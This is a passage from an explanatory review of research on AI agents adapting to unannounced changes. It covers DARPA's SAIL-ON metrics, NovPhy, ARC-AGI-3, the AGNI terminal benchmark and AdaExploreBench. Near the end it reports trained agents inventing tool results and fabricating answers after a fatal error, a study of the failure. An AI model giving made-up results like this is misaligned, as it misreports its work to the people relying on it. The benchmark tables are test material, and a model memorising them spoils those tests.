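| Effects discovered, in nine games | 920 | 449 |
| Share of those effects in the program | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Repeated action sequences, in nine games | 6.0% | 14.4% |

About three quarters of the improvement over the bare language model remained without the table, so most of it came from other parts of the system, such as the program and the planner. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, both turned nearly everything they observed into working code. The version without the table observed less because it kept repeating familiar actions, so the difficulty in those games was deciding where to look for evidence.

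Another experiment comes closer to Langley's problem, because it begins with a working model and then changes the world. In one game, the researchers changed how an existing object behaved, added new objects and relations, or changed a rule that applied everywhere. They gave each version of the system the same observations, so only the rewriting differed. When one object's behaviour changed, OPINE-World rewrote less code than versions that put everything in one function or strictly divided the code by type of object. Its advantage shrank when new objects and relations appeared, because these usually required changes in several parts of the program. Dividing the code by type sometimes led to far more rewriting, when the system had settled on the wrong types early and had to undo them. The study used only one game, but it suggests that piecemeal repair requires less rewriting when the concepts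 stay the same.

OPINE-World also ran on small grid worlds like those WorldCloner used. On its first attempt at a task with a locked door and a key, it used only 6% more actions than the shortest solution. WorldCloner needed 980,000 steps to adapt to a new key, but the comparison is rough, since the grids differed in size and OPINE-World faced no sudden change. The large gap still makes sense because OPINE-World can plan with a new rule as soon as it writes it, and its language model supplies prior knowledge of what keys are for.

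OPINE-World's method assumes a deterministic world. Suppose a worn lock opens on six attempts out of ten for no reason the agent can observe. WorldCloner's rules can represent this as chance, but OPINE-World would treat it as a sign of a missing concept and keep looking for one. In a real building, where sensors are noisy and people move things, an agent would have to decide which explanation to pursue. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that random or continuous worlds would require significant extensions.

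### Could any of these agents learn what a lift is?

To use the lift that replaced its corridor door, the delivery robot has to recognize that the steel panels are not a door, press a button, wait and step in. The table compares what each system would already need to have to do this.

| System | What it would need |
|---|---|
| HYDRA | A model that includes lifts, or something that behaves like one |
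| WorldCloner | Features that distinguish a lift from a door, and an action for pressing buttons |
| Architecture of Goel and colleagues | A label for the lift in its description of the scene, and movements that can press a button |
| Coltrane | Terms in its programming language from which it could build a rule about lifts |
| PDDL repair as tested | A predicate for lifts in the file |
| OPINE-World | A clear view of the lift and its button, and an action that can press it |

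HYDRA and the PDDL repairs adjust existing parts of a model. WorldCloner can add new rules, but only about features that someone chose in advance. If the lift worked only on weekdays and WorldCloner's features did not include the day of the week, it would register only that the button sometimes works.

The Minecraft and Monopoly agents can handle things they have never met, but their test worlds make this easier than a real office would. In *RAPid-Learn*'s example, the environment provides the new action for placing a tap. The Monopoly program likewise reports which action another player has performed. A robot's camera doesn't label a lift as "lift" or even as "new object". Goel and colleagues' architecture includes a neural network that can flag an unfamiliar image but doesn't identify what is unfamiliar about it. For this reason, they write, novelties that the agent detects only by sight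 are difficult to accommodate. They also call the agent's means of representing the world a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture.

OPINE-World comes closest to adding a concept, because it determines for itself how to divide the pixels into objects and which relations between them matter. It is still limited to its sensors and its list of basic actions. If the lift responded only to a staff card that the robot's camera couldn't see, no function of the pixels would explain why some people could use it.

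The language model had been trained on text about walls, keys and doors before it played any of the games, so the concept "blocked_right" was new to the program but not to the system as a whole. A robot that recognizes a lift from general knowledge delivers the parcel just as well, but a quick repair may show how much relevant knowledge the agent started with, rather than how well it learns from a few observations. The puzzle games reduce this advantage by leaving out instructions, although Courtis and colleagues describe the objects in one of them as a player, a key, a door and walls.

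## How is recovery measured, and what did DARPA's programme find?

HYDRA, Coltrane and the architecture of Goel and colleagues all came out of DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. SAIL-ON developed a common experiment for measuring how agents detect a change and recover from it. Its results showed that recovery depended less on detecting and diagnosing a change than Langley's scheme implies.

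### Keeping the changes secret

DARPA wanted principles for describing and quantifying novelty, AI systems that could cope with it, and tests in several domains. According to Holder and colleagues, it chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. The evaluation teams built software that introduced novelties into Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom, as well as into image recognition and human activity recognition, which involve no actions. The programme also had a military domain. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight of the programme's novelty types in three domains and the military one. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) reported that DARPA had allocated $1.2 million to the Monopoly team at USC and Purdue and would probably give it more.

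In its call for proposals, DARPA complained that researchers were inventing the novelties they used to test their own systems. A designer who plans to test the delivery robot by rehanging a door to open the other way may build the robot to try pulling whenever pushing fails. SAIL-ON therefore separated the people who created the novelties from those who designed the systems, and kept the test novelties secret from the designers.

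The secrecy could continue after a test. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presented a Monopoly agent that beat the other teams' agents on most measures. Its designers could not explain why it did badly on one group of novelties, because the evaluators had not revealed what those novelties were. Reviewers of such a paper can't check whether a change was new to the agent or whether the evaluators labelled its difficulty correctly. Evaluators could solve this by publishing each set of novelties once they had stopped using it.

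### One trial

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the procedure for a trial. In Monopoly, where a trial lasts 100 games, it works roughly like this:

1. The designers prepare their agent for ordinary Monopoly. The evaluators also choose a baseline agent, which plays the ordinary game well but has no means of adapting.
2. The trial starts with ordinary games. The agent doesn't know how many there will be.
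3. At some point the evaluators change the game without telling the agent, for example by raising the rent on properties with hotels. The change lasts until the end of the trial.
4. After each game, the evaluators record the result and whether the agent believes that something has changed.
5. The evaluators reset the agent to its original state and begin another trial, with the change at a different point.

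A plot of the agent's scores would be a novelty response curve with a single dip. Resetting the agent makes the trials comparable, but then they can't show whether an agent gets better at handling changes as it encounters more of them.

### Measuring detection

SAIL-ON measured the share of trials in which the agent correctly detected the change, reporting it only after it had happened. It also measured the share of trials with a false alarm before the change, and the average delay in the correctly detected trials. Suppose an agent plays four trials, each with a change from game 11 onwards. It raises its first alarm at game 12 in the first trial, game 20 in the second and game 7 in the third, and raises none in the fourth. It has correctly detected the change in 50% of the trials and raised a false alarm in 25%. One changed game passed before the alarm at game 12 and nine before the alarm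 at game 20, so the average delay is five games.

Ordinary accuracy measures would be misleading here. If a trial has 10 normal games and 100 changed ones, an agent that always reports a change is right 91% of the time. In an Angry Birds experiment by Pinto and colleagues, one agent had an F1 score of 0.96 even though it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials.

The share of correctly detected trials can also mislead. Imagine a detector that ignores the game and raises an alarm at random, with a 3% chance after each game. In a trial with 10 normal games and 40 changed ones, its chance of a correct detection is

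0.97¹⁰ × (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) ≈ 0.74 × 0.70 ≈ 52%.

This problem came up in practice when Musliner, Pelican and colleagues removed a partly random detector from their planning agent for Angry Birds, as they report in *OpenMIND*. The agent's share of correctly detected trials fell, but so did its false alarms, so evaluators need to report both figures. The imaginary detector would raise a false alarm in 26% of trials.

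### Measuring recovery

SAIL-ON used two main measures of recovery. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent with the baseline agent before the change:

NRP = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it.

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares them after the change:

PTI = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after the change + baseline's score after the change).

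Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before a change and 30% afterwards, while an adaptive agent wins 60% afterwards. Then

NRP = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and PTI = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) ≈ 0.67.

The agent has reached three quarters of normal performance. Its PTI is above 0.5, so it is doing better than an agent that can't adapt.

If two agents face the same single change and are compared with the same baseline, they rank in the same order on both measures, because both measures rise with the agent's score. But the order can differ when evaluators average over several changes. In the following example, the baseline scores 0.80 before either change.

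| | Score after a mild change | Score after a severe change | Average NRP | Average PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Agent A recovers completely from the mild change and gains nothing on the severe one. Agent B only doubles a very low score, but it scores higher on PTI because the baseline did so badly. Someone who needs an agent to keep working at a normal level would look at NRP, while a researcher testing whether an adaptation method helps would look at PTI.

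Real results also depend on which baseline score is used for comparison. After one change that made Angry Birds harder, an agent that Pinto and colleagues tested scored about a seventh of the baseline's pre-change score, but nearly three times the baseline's post-change score.

Neither measure shows whether the agent adapted. An agent that won 60% of games both before and after the change would get the same 0.75 and 0.67. SAIL-ON also calculated some of its measures separately for the first and last 10% of the changed games, which reveals gradual improvement. But if the two figures are equal, the agent may have adapted at once or never needed to adapt.

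### Winning without noticing

Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not directly depend on how accurately it detected the change. The Monopoly results of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues illustrate this. Their agent won 76% of ordinary games against three baseline opponents. The table shows how often it correctly detected each kind of change and how many games it won afterwards.

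| What changed | Labelled "easy" | Labelled "medium" | Labelled "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of objects or actions | Detected 40%, won 71% | Detected 47%, won 65% | Detected 48%, won 29% |
| Attributes, such as rents | Detected 90%, won 70% | Detected 90%, won 94% | Detected 75%, won 62% |
| Representation, such as the order of properties | Detected 32–52%, won 75–82% (all three levels) | | |

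When the evaluators made "hard" changes to the representation, the agent detected only a third of them but still won 82% of its games. When they made "hard" changes to classes, it detected 48% but won only 29% of its games. Among competing agents, the best detection rate for these class changes was 24% and the best win rate was 43%.

The agent could cope with changes it had not reported because it read many current values, such as rents, directly from the game and used them to evaluate each move. It played against baseline agents, and when it won more games after a change, that may be just because the change hurt those opponents more.

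Holder and colleagues found that some agents were unaffected by a novelty because their method did not depend on the details that had changed. For example, an underwater vehicle that turned towards its target every few seconds would still reach it in a moderate current, though along a slightly curved path, even if it had no model of currents.

Crude tactics also worked. The agent built by Musliner and colleagues could remove an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a fence in Minecraft, or stop trying to break a block after repeated failures. If it saw no pigs in Angry Birds but the game continued, it shot at anything. Its designers concluded that general tactics can be effective without explaining the novelty, and that some random behaviour would help an agent get past certain obstacles it had not detected.

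Several teams developed ways to characterize novelties, but Holder and colleagues report that this did not significantly improve adaptation. This may be partly because agents in the final phase had to describe changes in terms of the eight novelty types. The name of a type doesn't identify what the agent should change in its model, so it is much less useful than HYDRA's discovery that gravity has fallen from 10 to 8.

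Results from the military domain could not show whether characterization helps agents succeed, because the scoring already linked the two. Chadwick and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for a successful mission, 0.5 for aborting and 0 for failure, but their scoring table also counted accurate characterization as part of both success and a justified abort.

### Predicting difficulty

In its call, DARPA explicitly sought a theory of novelty with measures of how difficult each change would be for an AI system. The teams labelled novelties easy, medium or hard, and *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes their hope of predicting how difficult a novelty would be to detect, characterize and handle.

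The difficulty labels did not work well for the Monopoly agent, which, after changes to the representation, won 75% of games at the "easy" level, 78% at "medium" and 82% at "hard". In 2023, Doctor and colleagues proposed a framework that separates the complexity of a domain from the complexity that depends on the agent, and said it would allow quantitative predictions. Holder co-wrote that paper, but two years later Holder and colleagues concluded that there was still no clear way to measure difficulty in advance.

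### Angry Birds with new physics

*NovPhy* is a set of Angry Birds tasks that tests whether agents can reason about physics after a change. It includes one novelty for each of the eight types and applies each novelty to five kinds of problem: hitting a target with one force, using several forces, and making objects roll, fall or slide. Each of the 40 combinations has a matching set of normal tasks.

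The solution to every changed task has to involve the novelty. For example, the player may have to use newly magnetic wooden balls to pull a stone up a ramp. This prevents an agent from succeeding by avoiding the change, as some SAIL-ON agents may have done. The changed tasks also have different solutions from the normal ones. The designers acknowledge that this makes detection trivial in principle, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution no longer works.

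They tested 11 agents and 47 people who were not experienced players. People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first changed task. Four agents were tested on detection. The best, a planner called Datalab, correctly detected the change in about 45% of trials and typically took about eight tasks to do so. An agent that shot at random scored 28%, which is another reason to treat this measure with care.

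The researchers told the seven learning agents when the change arrived, so the agents did not have to detect it. The table shows the share of changed tasks that people and three versions of a DQN agent passed towards the end of a trial. One version stopped learning before the test, another continued ordinary reinforcement learning, and the third used NAPPING, a component designed for open-world learning.

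| Novelty | People | DQN, no further learning | DQN, still learning | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| Agents: a fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| Actions: an upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Interactions: round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| Relations: slingshot moves to the right-hand side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
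| Environment: gravity is upside down | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Goals: the air current pushes down | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| Events: a storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

People passed 84% of the tasks on average across the eight novelties, the agent with NAPPING passed 44%, and the agent that continued ordinary learning passed 19%. The agent with NAPPING did better than people on magnetic objects, but it had far more practice. Its figures come from the last 20 of 40 changed tasks, while people's come from the last two of four. After the same number of tasks as people, the agent had not caught up with them.

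The zeros occurred because the learning agents chose their shots with a trajectory planner that the researchers supplied, and that planner was based on the normal game. NAPPING could change which shot the agent chose but could not correct the planner, so even an agent built for open worlds relied on a fixed model. With gravity upside down, the agent that shot at random passed 3% of tasks, more than any other agent.

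The human results also show that people can recover from a change without detecting it. When the air current got stronger in tasks that needed only a small correction to the player's aim, people adapted equally well whether or not they noticed the change. In some other tasks, people who took longer to notice it tended to do worse. This doesn't prove that noticing sooner helped, since better players may be quicker both to notice a change and to adapt to it.

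### Does an agent need all four of Langley's components?

The SAIL-ON results suggest that an agent can sometimes do well with a flexible version of Langley's performance component, without monitoring, diagnosis or repair. An agent that already works out its actions from current observations may not need a separate step to detect that something changed or to explain what did.

But a SAIL-ON trial does little to reward an agent for finding the right explanation, because it contains only one lasting change and the agent then continues with the same kind of task. The underwater vehicle that mistook the effect of a current for a propeller fault would score as well as one with the correct diagnosis if the trial never required it to turn round. Evaluators could test the value of diagnosis by giving agents a new task after they recover, or by adding another change without resetting them.

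Agents unaffected by a change in their environment fall outside Langley's problem, but their owners would still be pleased with them. Designers therefore have good reason to look for robust methods before adding diagnosis.

The results provide less evidence on Langley's two hypotheses. One was that agents would recover more easily from changes in structures, such as categories and attributes, than from changes in processes. The scores for the new colour in *NovPhy* fit this, but a new colour barely affects how an agent should play. Upside-down gravity is a change in a physical process, and people handled it almost as well as the new colour. With only one novelty for each type, the benchmark can't separate the effect of the type from the effect of the example. *NovPhy* attributes people's lower scores on some novelties to how accurate the shots had to be.

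He also hypothesised that global changes would do more damage but allow faster recovery, because they provide more evidence. Upside-down gravity is a global change, since it affects every moving object. People recovered from it quickly, consistent with the hypothesis, but the agents did not recover within 40 tasks. They had plenty of evidence but could not use it to correct their trajectory planner. The hypothesis may therefore hold only for agents that can revise the affected part of their model.

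SAIL-ON's three major evaluations could have provided a broader test, but Holder and colleagues summarize the lessons without giving results for each agent and novelty type. Their article therefore does not show how many agents were merely unaffected or how small the benefit of characterization was. Other SAIL-ON results appear in separate papers and an online repository, but they need to be compared carefully because the formulas changed. In 2022, Pinto and colleagues calculated NRP by dividing the agent's score by the sum of that score and the baseline's earlier score. By that formula, the adaptive agent with an NRP of 0.75 would have scored 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.80) ≈ 0.43.

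## Has broad training solved the problem?

The agents that Langley had in mind in 2020 were each limited to one game, one robot body or one stretch of water. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools, such as a computer's command line, over many steps. Its training text covers doors, lifts, ferries and most other things people write about. Its defenders can reply to Langley that an agent with such broad training will rarely meet anything truly new, and that when it does, it can adapt during the task without special machinery for repair.

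### The reply to Langley

The first argument that broad training has solved the problem is that it covers more situations. In the framework of Boult and colleagues, novelty is relative to what an agent has experienced, so more varied training leaves fewer novelties. The delivery robot's planner failed when a lift replaced the corridor door because it had no term for lifts, but a language model has been trained on thousands of descriptions of them.

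A model may also be able to adapt to situations its training did not cover. Its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, are set during training and usually stay fixed once people start using it. But the output also depends on the context, which is everything the model receives as input, including the results of its own earlier actions. If the context shows that pushing a door has failed three times, the model can pull instead. Researchers call this in-context learning.

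Training can teach this skill to other kinds of agent too. Suppose designers train the underwater vehicle in thousands of simulated seas, each with a different current, and give its neural network a record of its recent movements. No fixed steering rule works in every sea, so training tends to produce a network that estimates the current from the record and steers against it. In a real sea, the vehicle might need only one ten-second leg to adjust.

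Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, developed tools for producing this variety. One of them, MAESTRO, trains an agent for two-player games on the pairs of opponent and environment in which the agent's estimated regret is highest. Samvelyan tested the resulting agents on racing tracks and game levels outside their training. In another chapter, Samvelyan searched for situations in which a strong football-playing program does badly and found many, including some that involve the offside rule.

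Even a very low rate of unfamiliar situations can matter in long tasks. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running into something the agent cannot handle, a task of 500 actions has a chance of

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of doing so.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that OPINE-World played, tests in-context learning directly. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that developers cannot train on them. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

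Scores have since risen to the top of the scale. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results for three models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results for GPT-6 Astra. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness using the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
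| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other type also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of these features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

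Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the higher score because of this difference. The difference does make it misleading to compare one company's model in its own harness with another's in the standard one. But if a model's weights don't change during a game, everything it learns about that game is in its context, so a harness that deletes its reasoning deletes some of what it has learned. The extra memory preserves the model's own work, so the higher score better measures how well the whole agent can adapt.

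GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. Astra built this model without a supplied structure like OPINE-World's. Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls this vindicating but says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended real tasks.

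Much smaller systems can do well too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a compressed open-weight model on one graphics card, without internet access. It tests guesses about a game with short sequences of actions, then saves to files the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts. It does not train its weights on the test games.

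These results support the claim that models can learn new rules from little experience. They are weaker evidence about Langley's problem, because a player who starts a strange game without instructions already knows there is something to learn, while the underwater vehicle gets no signal that expertise that has always worked may now be wrong.

There is also less evidence about how the newest models perform outside games. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on ordinary work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The models may have fallen short for reasons other than a failure to adapt.

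### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recover when something they take for granted is false. Each task is done on a computer's command line and consists of an instruction, a software environment and a script that checks the result. For example, an agent told to save a file in the folder /workspace will normally assume that it has permission to write there. If the researchers make the folder read-only, the agent can still complete the task by restoring write permission.

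A random change would often make no difference or make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI, a program that finds changes that matter. It uses the language model GPT-5.5 throughout and works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task several times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. AGNI examines these attempts and lists the assumptions behind them that the instruction does not mention.
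3. It proposes changes that would make an assumption false. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the altered environment and writes a solution adapted to it. It keeps the change only if the adapted solution works and the original reference solution fails.
5. The model attempts the altered task and must succeed at least once. AGNI then reads the successful attempts turn by turn to check that the agent met the change and adapted to it without cheating.

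The instruction and the checking script stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
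| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

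Every model did worse on every collection. How well a model did on the original tasks also did not reliably predict how well it adapted. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but finished more than 12 points behind both.

These percentages do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because AGNI keeps only changes that defeat the original solution. GPT-5.5 helped build the test, which could also have affected its own score. The changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which could lower its score, but AGNI drops any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solves, which could raise it. The changes still affected the other models. Across the three collections, at least 90% of attempts ran into the altered part of the environment, and at most 2.7% succeeded by avoiding it.

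### Knowing what to do, once told

A model trained on millions of pages about computers can explain what a read-only folder is. The agents may have failed because they could not handle the changed conditions, or because they did not work out what had changed. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to respond, and calculated how much of the lost performance this recovered.

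Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones, and 81% of the altered ones when it knows about the change. It has recovered

(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70%

of the loss. On Endless Terminals, the real average over the seven models was 71.7%, and the individual figures ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and rethink a strategy halfway through. The rest came from the difficulty of acting under the new conditions even with full knowledge of them.

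This partly supports the reply to Langley. Broad training had given the models most of the concepts they needed, so their problem differed from that of a robot with no term for lifts. But the models did not always use those concepts to explain failures.

Comparing GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.20 shows where the explanation was missing. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read the attempts at the altered Endless Terminals tasks and recorded how far each agent got.

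| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change equally often, but GPT-5.5 reached a diagnosis in about 97% of the cases it had recognized and Grok-4.20 in only 69%. Weaker models tended to repeat the approach that had failed and to give up early. Stronger models took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on an altered task than on the original, while weaker ones added less than one.

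Some of the difference in the last row reflects general skill, since Grok-4.20 completed only 71.9% of the original tasks. The judge may also find it easier to follow reasoning that resembles its own. But the gap in diagnosis is large, and the final results, which come from the checking scripts, show a gap in the same direction.

SAIL-ON's evaluators had found that characterizing a change did little to improve adaptation. The difference probably lies in the tests. Some of SAIL-ON's agents could ignore a change and still do well, whereas AGNI discards any change that doesn't break the original solution. When the old strategy is certain to fail, an agent gains much more from finding out why.

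More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the altered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting and scored about four points lower at the highest. Singh and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Because those models learn unfamiliar games so quickly, they may well diagnose these failures better than GPT-5.5 did.

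### Can training teach an agent to doubt its assumptions?

If agents fail because training environments rarely break their assumptions, developers could train them in environments that do. Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They used three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. One contained only ordinary tasks, while half of the tasks in each of the other two were AGNI's altered versions. One of these mixed sets paired each altered task with its original.

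The table gives success rates on new tasks from Endless Terminals. GRPO and ECHO are reinforcement learning methods for language models. The last column is the altered-task score divided by the original-task score.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
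| Half altered, unpaired, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half altered, paired, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Paired, with labelled actions, GRPO | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary training with GRPO made the model better at the tasks but no better at maintaining its performance after a change. Training on altered tasks more than doubled its score on altered tasks while barely lowering its score on the original tasks. The small difference between the paired and unpaired sets could be due to chance, since the test had only 140 pairs of tasks.

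For the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. These labels resemble Langley's four components of performance, monitoring, diagnosis and repair. His division of labour therefore seems to help even in an agent without a separate part for each job. Giving the model extra reward for particular patterns of labels added at most one point on the altered tasks, and one of these schemes lowered the score to 25.1%.

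Training on altered tasks also raised the score on the harder TB-Lite collection, but only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The best version in the table still fails more than 60% of the altered Endless Terminals tasks. The results show that varied training helps a small model, but they don't show how much it would help a large one.

### Rules that change without notice

An AGNI task is altered before the agent arrives, so the agent never sees its strategy work and then stop working. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Langley's description by letting an agent learn a hidden rule and then changing the rule without notice.

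Suppose the agent reviews card payments for a bank and can approve, flag, hold or block each one. The right response depends on a hidden rule in which risk rises with the amount and the distance from the customer's home, and falls with the age of the account. The agent can invent test payments and see how good each response would have been. It decides how many tests to run before each batch of real cases. At some point the rule changes so that a new factor replaces an old one, such as failed logins replacing the amount, and another factor reverses, making old accounts riskier than new ones.

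The score gives partial credit for nearly correct choices. Random choices score 0% on average and perfect ones 100%. The last column measures how accurately the model could report what had changed in the rule.

| Model | Score | Different tests per episode | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 88 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 113 | 45% |
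| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 13 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 5 | 6% |

Six of the models learned enough for the change to lower their scores. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. On a novelty response curve, for example, a model that had settled at 70% would drop to about 43% and recover only to somewhere between 51% and 63%.

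In 36% of the episodes where Wang and colleagues could compare the agent's descriptions of the rule, the agent gave the same one before and after the change. Agents also identified replaced factors more often than reversed ones. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in 4.1%. An agent that already knows that account age matters has less reason to check whether its effect has changed.

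If an agent repeats an old test and the same payment now calls for a different response, the rule must have changed. Most of the stronger models tended to identify more of the change in episodes where they repeated more tests. But making agents run more tests did not help, and the average score fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative tests, but did not measure this directly.

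The standard version of the benchmark also removes old cases and the agent's choices from its context, leaving only the scores and the results of its own tests. This isolates the agent's skill at gathering evidence, but it also removes some of the memory that in-context learning depends on, much as the standard harness did in ARC-AGI-3. Scores rose by an average of 9.4 points when the researchers left the old cases in place, and by 6.2 when they removed the rule change instead. A deployed agent would usually have its old records, so the standard scores probably understate what these models could do in practice.

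GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are recent, but neither is its maker's strongest model. The benchmark's results are therefore weak evidence about the best agents of December 2026.

### Agents trained where nothing changes

In July 2026, Lv, Wu and colleagues reported that further training in a static setting can teach a broadly trained model to ignore signs that its tools no longer work as expected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, to look up places and do calculations with a fixed set of tools. One version learned by imitating correct examples and another by reinforcement learning. Both became nearly perfect at these tasks as long as nothing changed.

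The researchers then altered the tools and their outputs. In one test, they kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to prohibit its use. In another, a tool returned a message that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. In a third, they reversed the order in which two tools had to run. In a fourth, a tool returned a fatal error with no alternative, so the agent should have reported that the task was impossible.

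The version trained by imitation often treated a message to switch tools as a successful result, and invented the data a successful call would have returned. The version trained by reinforcement learning followed such messages much better. Both did badly when the order of the tools was reversed, because they kept using the order from training even though the documentation gave the new one.

The agents made different mistakes when they met the fatal error. The imitating agent usually ignored it. The reinforcement learner often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which was designed as if every task had a solution and gave no credit for stopping.

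They also tried imitation training in which 30% of the examples were altered. The table shows how accuracy differs from the unchanged setting, in percentage points. The last row instead shows the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary imitation | With altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool now forbidden | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
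| Tool names its replacement | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Impossible tasks refused | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Ordinary imitation made the model more fragile, while the altered examples removed most of the damage. The model with the near-perfect refusal rate stayed accurate on the solvable tasks, so it was not refusing everything.

The researchers kept the test's exact patterns out of the training data, but the training and test data still shared general types of disturbance, such as redirected tools and fatal errors. The improvement may not extend to types absent from training. The study also used a small model in an artificial setting, so it provides little evidence about the limits of current leading models. It does show that specializing a broadly trained model in a fixed environment can give it a closed-world assumption that it did not have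 before.

### Should an agent keep learning after deployment?

All the training in these studies took place before the test, and researchers disagree about whether that can ever be enough. Some expect varied training and a good memory to be sufficient, so that the weights can stay fixed between releases. Others think an agent must keep updating its weights for as long as it operates.

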